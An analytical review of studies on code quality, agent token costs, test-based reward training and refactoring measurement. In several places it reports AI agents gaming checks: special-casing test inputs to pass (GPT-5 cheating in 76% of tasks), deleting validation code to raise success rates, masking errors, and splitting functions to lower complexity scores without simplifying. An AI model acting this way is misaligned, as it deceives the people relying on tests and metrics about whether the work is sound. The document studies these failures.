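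Bun had an advantage that most projects lack. Willison (2026) points to its test suite, which contains a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. The agents could use it to compare the new program's behavior with the old one's. The rewrite was meant to get rid of memory errors, so it doesn't show whether the new code is easier to maintain.

### The same program, clean and messy

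Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of codebases at SonarSource because real projects that differ in code quality also differ in age, language and team. Both versions in a pair do the same thing and use the same dependencies, but one has far more SonarQube warnings. To make three of the pairs, agents worsened clean code, for example by copying logic and merging small functions into large ones. To make the other three, agents fixed the warnings in ordinary code. Tests checked that behavior stayed the same.

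The researchers then gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33 tasks. Each description covered only what a user would see, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. It attempted every task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs. The table shows how results on the cleaner version differed:

| Tasks | Number | Pass rate | Input tokens | Repeat visits to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
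| In one dense function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Controls, in code that was identical | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0%* |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

*Three repeat visits on a single task.

The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on cleaner code (91.3%) as on messier code (92.1%), but it produced 8.5% fewer output tokens on cleaner code. In all six pairs, it also reopened files it had already edited less often on the cleaner code. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these repeat visits as a sign of uncertainty about the earlier edit.

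The evidence for the token saving is weaker. Across ten runs of the same task on the same code, the run that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest. Excluding the control tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleaner code made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than 40% of the time. Token use also differed by 3.8% on the control tasks, where the agent worked on identical code. The true saving could plausibly be 7% or close to zero.

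Two tasks help explain the spread. In BCEL, a Java library, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper and used 35% fewer input tokens. In the Genie project, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens. Fewer warnings seem to help when the cleanup also makes code easier to find.

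SonarSource sells SonarQube, and its staff chose the codebases and wrote the tasks. The company tells customers in a summary that the cleaner version in every pair was cheaper to run, but in the paper the agent used about 5% more input tokens on the cleaner version of Genie. The tests covered only the new feature, so the experiment could have missed inherited regressions, the hidden faults that did the most damage in SWE-Maintain.

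### Higher figures from CodeScene

CodeScene, whose CodeHealth score appeared in the recipe-website trial, makes the stronger claim in *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage* that agents use up to 50% more tokens on unhealthy code. The post ends by recommending a CodeScene product to reduce the waste.

Part of that claim comes from *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put each of about 24,600 solutions to programming-contest problems into a single prompt that asked a small open model to write tests. The median prompt was 45% longer for the least healthy Java files than for the healthiest, and 44% longer in C++. These figures reflect the number of tokens in each file and don't include those an agent would use to explore a codebase. In Python, the link between code health and token count essentially disappeared once the researchers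 controlled for the number of lines.

CodeScene also reports that an agent used around 120% more output tokens when refactoring unhealthy Java code. But unhealthy code has more to refactor, which may account for much of the extra output.

Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*. They registered their analysis in advance and ran 465 agent-written pull requests through a system in which four agents review the change and a fifth fixes what they find. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. A typical healthy pull request (9.7 out of 10) used 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one (2.8). For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was about 91,000 tokens, or at most 27 cents at $3 per million tokens.

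File length could account for the whole difference in token use. The median file was 2,146 lines long in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group, and once the researchers adjusted for length, CodeHealth no longer predicted token use. They argue that long files are part of bad structure, so the adjustment removes some of the real effect. That seems fair, but it also means that a team shouldn't expect to save tokens by raising its CodeHealth score without shortening its files.

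Fixes used more tokens in code with complex functions and conditions, but not in code with duplication. However, token use doesn't measure the main danger of duplication, which is that an agent will edit one copy of a rule and miss the other. An agent that makes this mistake does less work than one that updates both copies.

There is also some evidence that stronger agents are less sensitive to code quality. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code when refactoring it, but it found no significant difference for Claude Code.

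### Splitting up a 17,155-line file

*The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, tracks how an agent's costs change during a cleanup, whereas the studies above compare existing code. Its author had built an application of about 150,000 lines entirely with agents and had rarely looked at the code. The part that reads and writes stored data had grown into a single, repetitive file of 17,155 lines.

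The experiment covered only that file. Claude planned a series of refactorings and applied them one at a time. After each stage, a fresh agent made the same small change, which let users "watch" an item, and reported how much text it had read. The author then discarded the change so that every agent started with the same knowledge.

| Stage | Lines in module | Lines in longest file | Input tokens per change | Seconds per change |
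|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 342 |
| After six steps, mostly removing repetition | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 1,353 |
| After moving code into separate files | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 | 523 |
| After splitting the largest remaining part | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 | 454 |

Input tokens fell by 83%, although the module had almost as much code as before. The savings came from splitting the module, which let the agent open one small file instead of most of a huge one. Removing repetition didn't reduce token use by itself, though the author thinks it helped prepare the code for the split. At $3 per million tokens, each change cost 39.7 cents less. Changes weren't faster, but slow test runs on an overloaded machine make the times hard to interpret.

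The experiment covered one application, one type of change and one run per stage. The agents also made the change in the refactored file itself, where the saving should be largest. The token counts are estimates based on the agents' reports of what they read. They probably understate the saving, because on every later turn an agent resends what it has already read, though usually at a much lower price.

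The cleanup needed more human help than people who raise this objection assume. Claude chose refactorings that closely followed hints in the prompt, but it skipped the most valuable one and had to go back and do it later. The application's normal workflow already included a refactoring step, but that step had never fixed this file.

### How many changes repay a cleanup

A cleanup pays for itself after this many changes:

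changes needed = cost of the cleanup ÷ saving per later change

The Thoughtworks author didn't count the tokens used for the cleanup but estimates that the cleanup and the design of the experiment together took fewer than five million. The table uses five million for the cleanup and assumes that all tokens cost $3 per million, that every later change saves as much as the test change did, and that a developer costs $100 an hour.

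| Assumptions | Cleanup | Saving per change | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $15 | $0.40 | 38 |
| Tokens only, but a saving of 7.1% instead of 83% | $15 | $0.03 | 441 |
| A developer also spends two hours on the cleanup | $215 | $0.40 | about 540 |
| The same, and each later change takes a reviewer one minute less | $215 | $2.06 | about 104 |

In a busy module, agents may make 38 changes in a week. But two hours of a developer's time cost far more than all the tokens, and saving one minute of review is worth about four times as much as the tokens saved on a change. If cleanup makes code even slightly quicker for people to review, that matters more than its effect on agents.

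If token prices drop by 90% before the cleanup starts, the cost of the cleanup and the later savings both fall by 90%, so the break-even point in the first row is still 38 changes. A drop after the cleanup raises the break-even point because it reduces only the savings. If prices halve every year, the savings over all future years add up to only twice the first year's savings, and a module that gets fewer than 19 changes a year would never repay the $15 cleanup.

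Waiting a year is also the better choice for such a module, because halving the cost of the cleanup saves more than the delay loses. So Duffield's negative interest rate does apply to code that rarely changes. For a module with 100 changes a year, waiting would save $7.50 on the cleanup but lose $40.

When people have to supervise the cleanup, cheaper tokens make it harder to recover the cost through token savings. If token prices halve, the break-even point in the third row rises from about 540 changes to about 1,050, because each change saves less money while the developer's two hours cost the same. The break-even point in the fourth row rises only from 104 to 111.

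Token prices are falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous version. At its prices, the tokens used to rewrite Bun would cost about $89,000 instead of $165,000. But lower token prices don't guarantee that a code change will cost less, because newer models often use more tokens. On the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, several recent models at high effort cost more than twice as much per checkpoint as GPT 5.5 without solving many more checkpoints.

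### Costs outside the token bill

The objection that cheaper maintenance by agents offsets added complexity is weakest for work that agents don't do. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review, but the load on each remaining human reviewer still roughly doubled.

OpenAI built a product whose code came entirely from its agent, Codex. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. But human review became the main bottleneck, and the whole team spent every Friday finding and removing bad code, according to ZenML's *Harness engineering building software where humans steer and agents execute*. The commentary *Harness Engineering* describes how the team also uses agents to look for inconsistencies at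 regular intervals. This supports the idea that agents can do much of the cleanup, but not the idea that bad code can be left in place, since the team chose to remove it despite having almost unlimited access to cheap agents.

Agents also don't clean up code by default. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' study, the fixing agent wasn't told to improve CodeHealth, and it left the typical pull request's score unchanged. When the score did change, it fell more often than it rose.

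Even rare outages and security flaws can outweigh any token savings. Suppose messy code adds a 1-in-10,000 chance that a change causes an hour's outage. At the $100,000 an hour in DORA's example, the expected cost is $10 per change, about 25 times what the Thoughtworks cleanup saved. Nobody has measured that probability, so the calculation shows only how low it would have to be for teams to ignore it. For security, *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, at the time of Heartbleed. That 2014 flaw let attackers read servers' memory. A better model could rewrite such code later, but it couldn't recover data that attackers had already taken.

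Replacing code is also difficult because it requires knowing what the old code did. The delivery-fee function adds its surcharge above 20 kilograms but not at exactly 20. If no test or document records that, an agent rewriting the function from a description may get it wrong, and a large program contains thousands of such details. The problem is worse when people no longer understand the code, because there may be nobody who remembers which details were deliberate.

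The pseudonymous blogger One Happy Fellow describes a worst case in which each new model lets a team pile up more code, until model improvements slow down and the system is too complicated for any person or model to repair cheaply. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. But even the Phoenix Architecture, which calls for developers to stop treating code as precious, predicts that large, tangled codebases will collapse as AI speeds up change, and recommends small parts with clear boundaries. The file in the Thoughtworks experiment had such a boundary, so agents could rearrange the code behind it without touching the rest of the application. Cheap replacement may make the code inside each part matter less, but it depends on somebody keeping the parts separate.

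## Whether training rewards favor adding code

The usual reward for training coding agents ignores simplicity, so a solution that passes the tests earns the full reward however long it is. There are plausible reasons to expect that such rewards also push agents toward adding code, but nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the size or complexity of a model's code before and after this kind of training.

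### How reinforcement learning on code works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and an algorithm then makes the choices that scored well more likely. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model this way on issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. The basic steps are typical:

1. The model receives a codebase and the description of an issue.
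2. It attempts the issue several times (six in this case), reading files, running commands and submitting a patch each time. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. A grader runs tests on each patch.
4. Each attempt gets a number, the reward.
5. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

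This version of the update is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For the reward, *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a common formula, in which each test contributes 1 if the program passes it and 0 if it doesn't:

reward = test 1 × test 2 × … × last test

A single failed test makes the product 0, which is the same rule that determines whether a patch counts as resolved on SWE-bench. Some researchers instead use the share of tests passed, or add smaller rewards for other things. For example, Mohsin and colleagues also reward an agent for writing tests that catch faulty patches, but they set the weights so that a correct patch always scores higher than an incorrect one. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that functional correctness is the shared basis of rewards for code generation.

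Suppose a model makes six attempts at the same issue:

| Lines added | Result | Reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All tests pass | 1 | +0.71 |
| 45 | All tests pass | 1 | +0.71 |
| 80 | All tests pass | 1 | +0.71 |
| 200 | All tests pass | 1 | +0.71 |
| 12 | One test fails | 0 | −1.41 |
| 60 | Every test fails | 0 | −1.41 |

The relative score in the last column is the reward minus the group's average (0.67), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.47). The 10-line and 200-line solutions get the same score. If all six attempts had passed, every relative score would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the task even though one solution was 20 times as long as another.

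Rewards based only on tests give simple and complex code the same score if both pass. *RLPF* (2026) makes a similar point about speed, that such training doesn't teach a model to choose the faster of two correct programs. This doesn't by itself make code longer, because a model that already writes tidy code can keep doing so.

These rewards favor adding code only if patches that add code pass the tests more often than patches that simplify it.

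### Why adding code might pay

Suppose the delivery company wants to charge more for parcels to islands. An agent can add a special case to the fee function or rewrite the function so that one table holds all the surcharges. Suppose the special case passes the tests 90% of the time and the rewrite 84% of the time, because the rewrite affects more existing behavior.

The average reward is then 0.90 for the special case and 0.84 for the rewrite. If the agent tries each equally often, the overall average is 0.87. The special case is 0.03 above that average and the rewrite is 0.03 below, so training makes the special case more common, even though the rewrite nearly always works too.

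A small gap can have a large effect over many updates. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of choosing the special case by e^0.06, or about 1.06. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they reach about 20 to 1 after 50 updates, and the agent then chooses the special case 95% of the time. Real training is noisier and covers many kinds of task at once, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its speed.

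The rewrite could still be the better choice for the company. If a failed attempt wastes an hour of someone's time, the extra six failures per hundred attempts waste an average of 3.6 minutes per attempt. If the tidier function saves one minute on each of the next ten changes, it saves ten minutes when the rewrite works, or an average of about 8.4 minutes per attempt. But the training episode ends when the tests run, before anybody makes those ten changes, so the reward reflects the extra failures and not the time saved.

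The 90% and 84% are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real pass rates. But there are several reasons to think a gap like this exists.

Deleting or merging code can break behavior that an existing test covers, while adding a conditional branch usually leaves existing behavior unchanged. Tests can also reject a correct rewrite. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that the tests in a pull request "can be overly strict" because developers wrote them to check one specific change. For example, if a hidden test calls a helper function by name, an agent that merges that helper into another function fails the test even if the program still works.

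Defensive code can also prevent failures, and some rewards encourage it directly. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of −1 to a program that can't run, for instance because it raises an error, and at least 0 to one that runs but gives only wrong answers. A model could therefore raise its reward by catching every error and returning something, which is the error masking that GitClear counts. An all-or-nothing reward encourages this less, because hiding an error helps only if every test then passes.

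The choice of tasks may matter as much as the reward. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks need a fail-to-pass test for each task. Pure refactoring leaves behavior unchanged, so a test of behavior gives the same result before and after. SWE-Maintain leaves out pure refactoring, and 240 of the 300 changes that Pan and colleagues chose for it are bug fixes, new features or changes in behavior. When a suitable commit had no usable tests, they wrote some from the task description, but this doesn't work for pure refactoring, which adds no new behavior to test.

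People also train models on these benchmarks. Mohsin and colleagues drew their training data from 230 of the SWE-bench Verified issues. A model that trains only on such tasks gets plenty of practice at fixing and extending code and almost none at simplifying it for its own sake. This imbalance doesn't make a longer patch score higher on any particular task, so it is more a lack of practice at simplifying than a preference for adding code.

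Training rewards may also favor shorter code on some tasks, because it has fewer places for bugs and so may pass more often. Rewards can also favor harmful deletions. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised an agent's success rate to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code.

Other models cheat by adding code, such as a special case that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected answer. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on a benchmark built to detect such cheating, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies. A test-based reward favors whatever makes the tests pass, so which of these habits it strengthens depends on the task and on what the tests don't check.

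### Code that passes the tests but not the review

An indifferent reward can do harm because code that passes the tests often isn't good code. The best evidence for this comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the pull requests. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

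Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without revealing who or what had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

On this scale, the models' merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. A reward based on these tests would have given all of those patches full marks.

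The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't properly fix the issue, or it has bugs.
- Broken code elsewhere: the patch fixes the issue but damages something unrelated.
- Code quality: the patch is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Only the last of these concerns maintainability, and it covers much more than length. The other two are faults that the tests missed. The study therefore shows that tests don't fully measure code quality, but not that agents write too much code.

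The problems maintainers found also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't really work. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Quality doesn't seem to decline steadily as models get better at passing tests, but METR's data can't separate the effect of training on tests from other changes between models.

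Several features of the study could have widened or narrowed the gap. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to a reviewer, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. It removed leftover debugging files from the patches before the review, so the study leaves out one kind of unnecessary code. The human patches for these issues changed only about 17 lines on average, and larger changes give an agent more room to write messy code.

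### Graders that prefer longer answers

Besides tests, rewards can come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. An AI model can also judge the answers directly.

Both kinds of grading can favor longer responses. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that gains in predicted ratings came largely from longer responses and traced the problem to the models that predict the ratings. Kadam also cites research that found a length bias in AI judges. If a developer trains a coding model with such a grader, the model could learn to write more code even if the extra length doesn't affect test results. This would support a version of the strong claim that applies to these graders but not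 to tests.

This bias may not extend to code. A longer explanation can seem more thorough to someone choosing between two chatbot answers, but an experienced maintainer may reject a patch because it is long. Kadam notes that none of this research studied code quality directly.

GRPO has a separate length bias because the original version divides each attempt's influence on the model by the attempt's length. If two failed attempts both get a relative score of −1.41, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, each token in the longer attempt is penalized only a quarter as much. Long failures therefore become more common than they should. For attempts that pass, the same division favors short ones. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding, quoted by Kadam, that GRPO "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

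A response includes the model's reasoning as well as its code, and the reasoning is often much longer. A long response could therefore change only two lines of code. According to Kadam, nobody seems to have directly measured whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

### Other explanations for extra code

If agents write more code than they need, the cause may be their initial training rather than reinforcement learning. Models first learn to program by predicting huge amounts of existing text, including public code of every quality. A model trained on many bloated programs may write bloated programs whatever the later rewards are.

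The evidence that flaws in training data carry over into generated code is stronger for security than for maintainability. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) reviews this research. Ten of the papers it covers link vulnerable training examples to insecure output, but only one links maintainability problems in training code to similar problems in generated code. Another paper in the review found that generated code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of the cases it examined, and suggests that models learned to check inputs from examples in their training data. If so, some defensive code comes from the training data rather than from rewards.

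The software around a model, which controls what the model sees and can do, also has a large effect on patch size. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared patches for the same benchmark from different agent systems. When a fixed workflow limited Claude 3.5 to set steps, its patches averaged 22 changed lines. In OpenHands, which lets the model choose its own steps, they averaged 474 lines and added about four new files. The developers' patches averaged about 39 lines.

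Training can't explain a difference of more than twentyfold between two systems that use the same model, but it could still affect what a model does when given more freedom. Newer models may also behave differently.

Prompts also affect the code, though not always as intended. When Kadam asked four models for better-quality code in a single attempt, their solutions became 9% to 14% longer and had an average of 0.26 to 0.39 more maintainability warnings each. By contrast, the prompt that Orlanski and colleagues used in SlopCodeBench named specific bad habits to avoid, and it made agents' code much tidier. Specific instructions probably give a model more to act on than a general request for quality, but the two studies' tasks were also very different.

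Limited context is another plausible cause. A model can read only so much at once, and an agent that never opens the file containing an existing function is likely to write a new one. A result from Mohsin and colleagues fits this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, they trained their model to imitate selected attempts at the same kind of task. On SWE-bench Pro, the number of files it read before its first edit rose from 4.7 to 6.8, and the typical patch shrank from 71 changed lines to 60. On SWE-bench Verified, it shrank from four lines to two. But the training changed several habits together and gave extra weight to attempts that took fewer steps, so the extra reading may not have caused the smaller patches.

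Finally, people ask agents for features more often than for cleanup, and more features need more code. This must explain part of the growth after projects adopt agents, but probably not all of it. In METR's first randomized trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for work they had forecast to take the same time. Complexity also rose after projects adopted Cursor, even when He and colleagues accounted for how much code the projects were adding. Users could still have contributed in both cases, for example by asking for harder features or letting a task grow once an agent made that easy.

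### Comparing a model before and after training

The best way to separate the effect of rewards from these other causes is to test the same model just before and just after reinforcement learning, with the same tasks, prompts and surrounding software. Yao and colleagues come closest to this. They trained small open models of three sizes with rewards based only on tests, as a comparison for their own method, which also rewards quality. The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

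| Share of solutions that | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all tests (programming problems) | 20% → 25% | 50% → 56% | 59% → 67% |
| Have no type-checker warnings (same problems) | 22% → 17% | 14% → 15% | 16% → 15% |
| Have no SQL-injection flaw (database tasks) | 54% → 5% | 46% → 8% | 88% → 6% |

A type checker is a static-analysis tool that flags problems such as missing labels for the kind of data a function accepts. Training on tests hardly changed these warnings in the two larger models, as expected if the reward neither encourages nor penalizes them. For the smallest model, the number of solutions without warnings fell from 113 to 90 out of 519, though some of that drop could be chance.

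The security result is much more worrying. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary input field, and the program runs it. After training, the number of safe solutions from the largest model fell from 75 out of 85 to 5. The tests checked whether a query returned the right data, which both safe and unsafe queries do. Training can therefore largely eliminate a good quality that the reward ignores, and the same could happen to simplicity.

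But this experiment doesn't show that training rewards favor adding code. An unsafe query isn't usually longer than a safe one, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure the size or complexity of the code. They also used small models from 2024 that wrote short, self-contained programs, and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed rather than only for passing all of them.

Mohsin and colleagues measured the length of the tests their agent writes to check its own patches, before and after reinforcement learning. The median test shrank from 42 lines to 33, while the number of conditions it checked rose from 0 to 11. Their reward gave credit for each condition that caught a faulty patch. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make code longer, at least when the reward measures what the code achieves in more detail than pass or fail. But this is little evidence about the strong claim,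 because it concerns test code and a reward designed to improve it.

Researchers who compare rewards usually look only at whether the resulting programs work. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges that its rewards might have ranked differently if it had measured readability or maintainability. The strong claim, that training rewards make code harder to maintain by favoring additions, is untested, since Kadam's review, which covers work through October 2026, found no study that measures how length bias or the exploitation of tests affects code quality.

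Kadam's own comparison of 13 current models provides some indirect evidence against a large effect, because the more capable models tended to write more maintainable code. If those models also had more reinforcement learning, which seems likely, then whatever else improved their code outweighed any push toward needless code. But companies may already reward their models for more than passing tests, and erosion scores on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard have hardly improved, so the comparison can't rule out that rewarding models only for passing tests is harmful.

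A company that trains these models could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. It would save a copy of a model before reinforcement learning, train another copy with test results as the only reward, and give both the same tasks. It would then compare lines added, lines deleted and complexity on the tasks that both copies solve. If it included other tasks, the trained copy could seem to write more code just because it solves harder problems that need larger patches. The company could also sort the untrained copy's patches into those that add a special case and those that simplify. Measuring how often each kind passes would replace the invented 90% and 84% with real numbers.

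## Measuring the quality of deletion and refactoring

A company that wants to reward agents for simplifying code first needs a way to recognize good simplification. Passing tests isn't enough. A better complexity score isn't enough either, because an agent can improve the score only by moving code around. On current benchmarks, the best agents score between 55% and 76% when told what to refactor, but when they have to choose for themselves, they rarely choose what the human developers chose.

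### What makes a change good

A good refactoring or deletion meets three conditions:

- The program still does what it did before, apart from anything the team meant to remove.
- Later changes to the code take less work.
- Nobody loses anything they need.

A deletion can meet either the first or the last condition without meeting the other. If the delivery company deletes a fax-ordering feature that no customer has used for years, the program's behavior changes, but nobody loses anything. If an agent deletes a comment explaining that the 20-kilogram limit comes from a contract with the courier, the program behaves exactly as before, but the next developer may raise the limit and break the contract.

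### Checking behavior

Teams usually run their existing tests after a refactoring, but these tests can be very weak. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes AI-written refactorings that left a function empty but still compiled and passed the project's tests.

Tests can also run a line of code without checking it properly. Suppose an agent tidies the delivery-fee function and writes "20 kilograms or more" where the original had "more than 20":

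| Parcel weight | Old fee for a nonmember | New fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 5 | 5 |
| 20 kg | 5 | 15 |
| 25 kg | 15 | 15 |

If the tests use only 10-kilogram and 25-kilogram parcels, both versions pass.

Mutation testing can reveal this weakness before anyone starts refactoring. A tool makes small faulty changes to the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass after that change, they would also miss the same mistake by an agent, so the team adds a test for exactly 20 kilograms. The method is slow on large programs, and some of the changes don't affect the program's behavior, so no test could detect them.

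A team can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs, such as last month's orders, and compare the results. A single 20-kilogram order would expose the mistake, and nobody has to work out the correct results in advance. But the comparison covers only the situations in those inputs, and the team has to keep the test from charging customers again.

### Code that looks dead

Dead code is code that a program no longer uses. Some of it can never run, such as a line that comes after a function has returned, and tools find this kind fairly well. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a score above 94% for detecting unused and unreachable code, on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. Code that could run but apparently doesn't is harder to judge.

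Teams can check this with usage data, by logging each time a piece of code runs. Suppose the delivery company's program contains this branch:

```python
if today.month == 12 and today.day == 31:
    send_annual_tax_report()
```

Logs from January to September show that the report never ran. The tests pass without the branch because they never set the date to December 31, and replaying June's orders gives the same results with or without it. An agent that relied on these checks would delete the branch, and the company might not find out until the tax office asked for the report.

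Static analysis would keep the branch because there is a path to it, but it would keep the abandoned fax feature for the same reason. It can also miss code that is in use. If a program calls a function whose name it reads from a database, that function may look unused even though it runs every day.

A team can reduce the risk of deleting code that is still needed by collecting usage data for more than a year, testing with different dates, and switching the code off for a while before deleting it. Even these steps wouldn't be enough for a backup payment system that runs only in emergencies, so somebody also has to know why the code exists.

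### Judging whether later changes get cheaper

The most direct way to check a refactoring is to make the same change to the code before and after it and compare the effort, as the Thoughtworks experiment did. Trivedi and Schmitt found only modest token savings in their cleaner codebases, and left open whether these savings compound as agents keep working on the same code.

Such experiments take time, so most teams rely on reviewers. A reviewer can judge whether a new function has a clear purpose, which no test can measure. But reviewers disagree a lot, as METR's study of maintainers showed. Complexity scores take less work and are more consistent, but they are easier to improve without simplifying the code.

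### How splitting a function hides complexity

Take a function with 11 decision points, which gives it a cyclomatic complexity of 12. An agent moves part of it into a new function, leaving six decision points in one and five in the other:

| | One function | Two functions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 11 | 11 |
| Highest complexity | 12 | 7 |
| Total complexity | 12 | 13 |
| Functions that count as eroded | 1 | 0 |

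SlopCodeBench's erosion score counts only functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one such function and an agent splits it into functions with a complexity of 10 or less, the score drops to zero, even though every branch is still in the code.

The split may still be an improvement, but the erosion score is the same whether it is or not. If one function now calculates the fee and the other chooses a courier, a developer who changes the courier rules can ignore the fee calculation. But if the two functions pass eight variables back and forth, the developer has to read both and is probably worse off than before.

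Agents seem to respond to complexity scores largely by splitting functions. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents a report after each turn that changed code. The report listed every changed function with a complexity above 6. A control group got the same general instructions but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the reports removed nearly all the remaining erosion for all four models. For GPT-6 Luna, erosion fell from about 0.70 to almost zero.

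The researchers then recalculated erosion as if each function with only one caller were still part of that caller. For the three models that had substantial erosion in the control group, 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. The recalculation probably understates the benefit, because it also undoes useful splits. Total branching fell by 14% to 21% for the same models, so the agents had simplified some of the code. But on a second benchmark, where agents rebuild Python libraries, total branching hardly changed for two of the three models.

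It is much harder to improve total branching, or erosion measured after merging single-use functions, just by splitting functions. A team that tracks complexity should report at least one of these measures alongside the usual score.

### What agents refactor in open-source projects

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits by agents to 1,613 Java projects. Each operation counts separately, even renaming one variable. About a quarter of the commits (26.1%) stated an intention to refactor, and those contained 32,611 of the operations. The table compares them with human refactorings from an earlier study:

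| Level | Example | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: changes only how other code refers to something | Renaming a function | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium: changes that and the code inside | Moving part of a function into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low: changes only the code inside a function | Renaming a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

Agents do slightly more low-level work, but the two profiles are very similar. "High-level" doesn't mean architectural here, since renaming a function counts.

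Agents and humans differ more in why they refactor. Only 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits were mainly about removing duplication, compared with 13.7% of human refactoring in a study of Microsoft developers. The comparison is rough because an AI model inferred the agents' reasons from their commits, and the human figure comes from one company years earlier.

The measured effect on quality was small. Medium-level refactorings shortened the affected class (a group of related functions and data) by a median of about 15 lines and reduced the total complexity of its functions by about 2. The median change in the number of code smells was zero, although a few commits removed many. Human refactoring often fails to remove code smells too. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed smells and more than 30% introduced new ones.

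Even the small gains may be partly unreal, because the researchers measured the class that the agent refactored but not the new classes that received some of its code. As with the split function, a class may be smaller only because its code moved elsewhere. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, and other agents may refactor differently.

### Deleting too little and too much

Models often work around code that a developer would delete. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from five models with the developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified. In 29% of the model patches that passed the tests, the model kept logic that the developer had removed, and added a condition to bypass it. The result works, but the next reader has to figure out whether the old logic still matters.

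For 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the developer's fix, the researchers wrote extra checks that fail if specific old code remains. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, but both the original tests and the extra checks in only 41.9%. A fix that keeps the old code can be valid, so the difference isn't an error rate.

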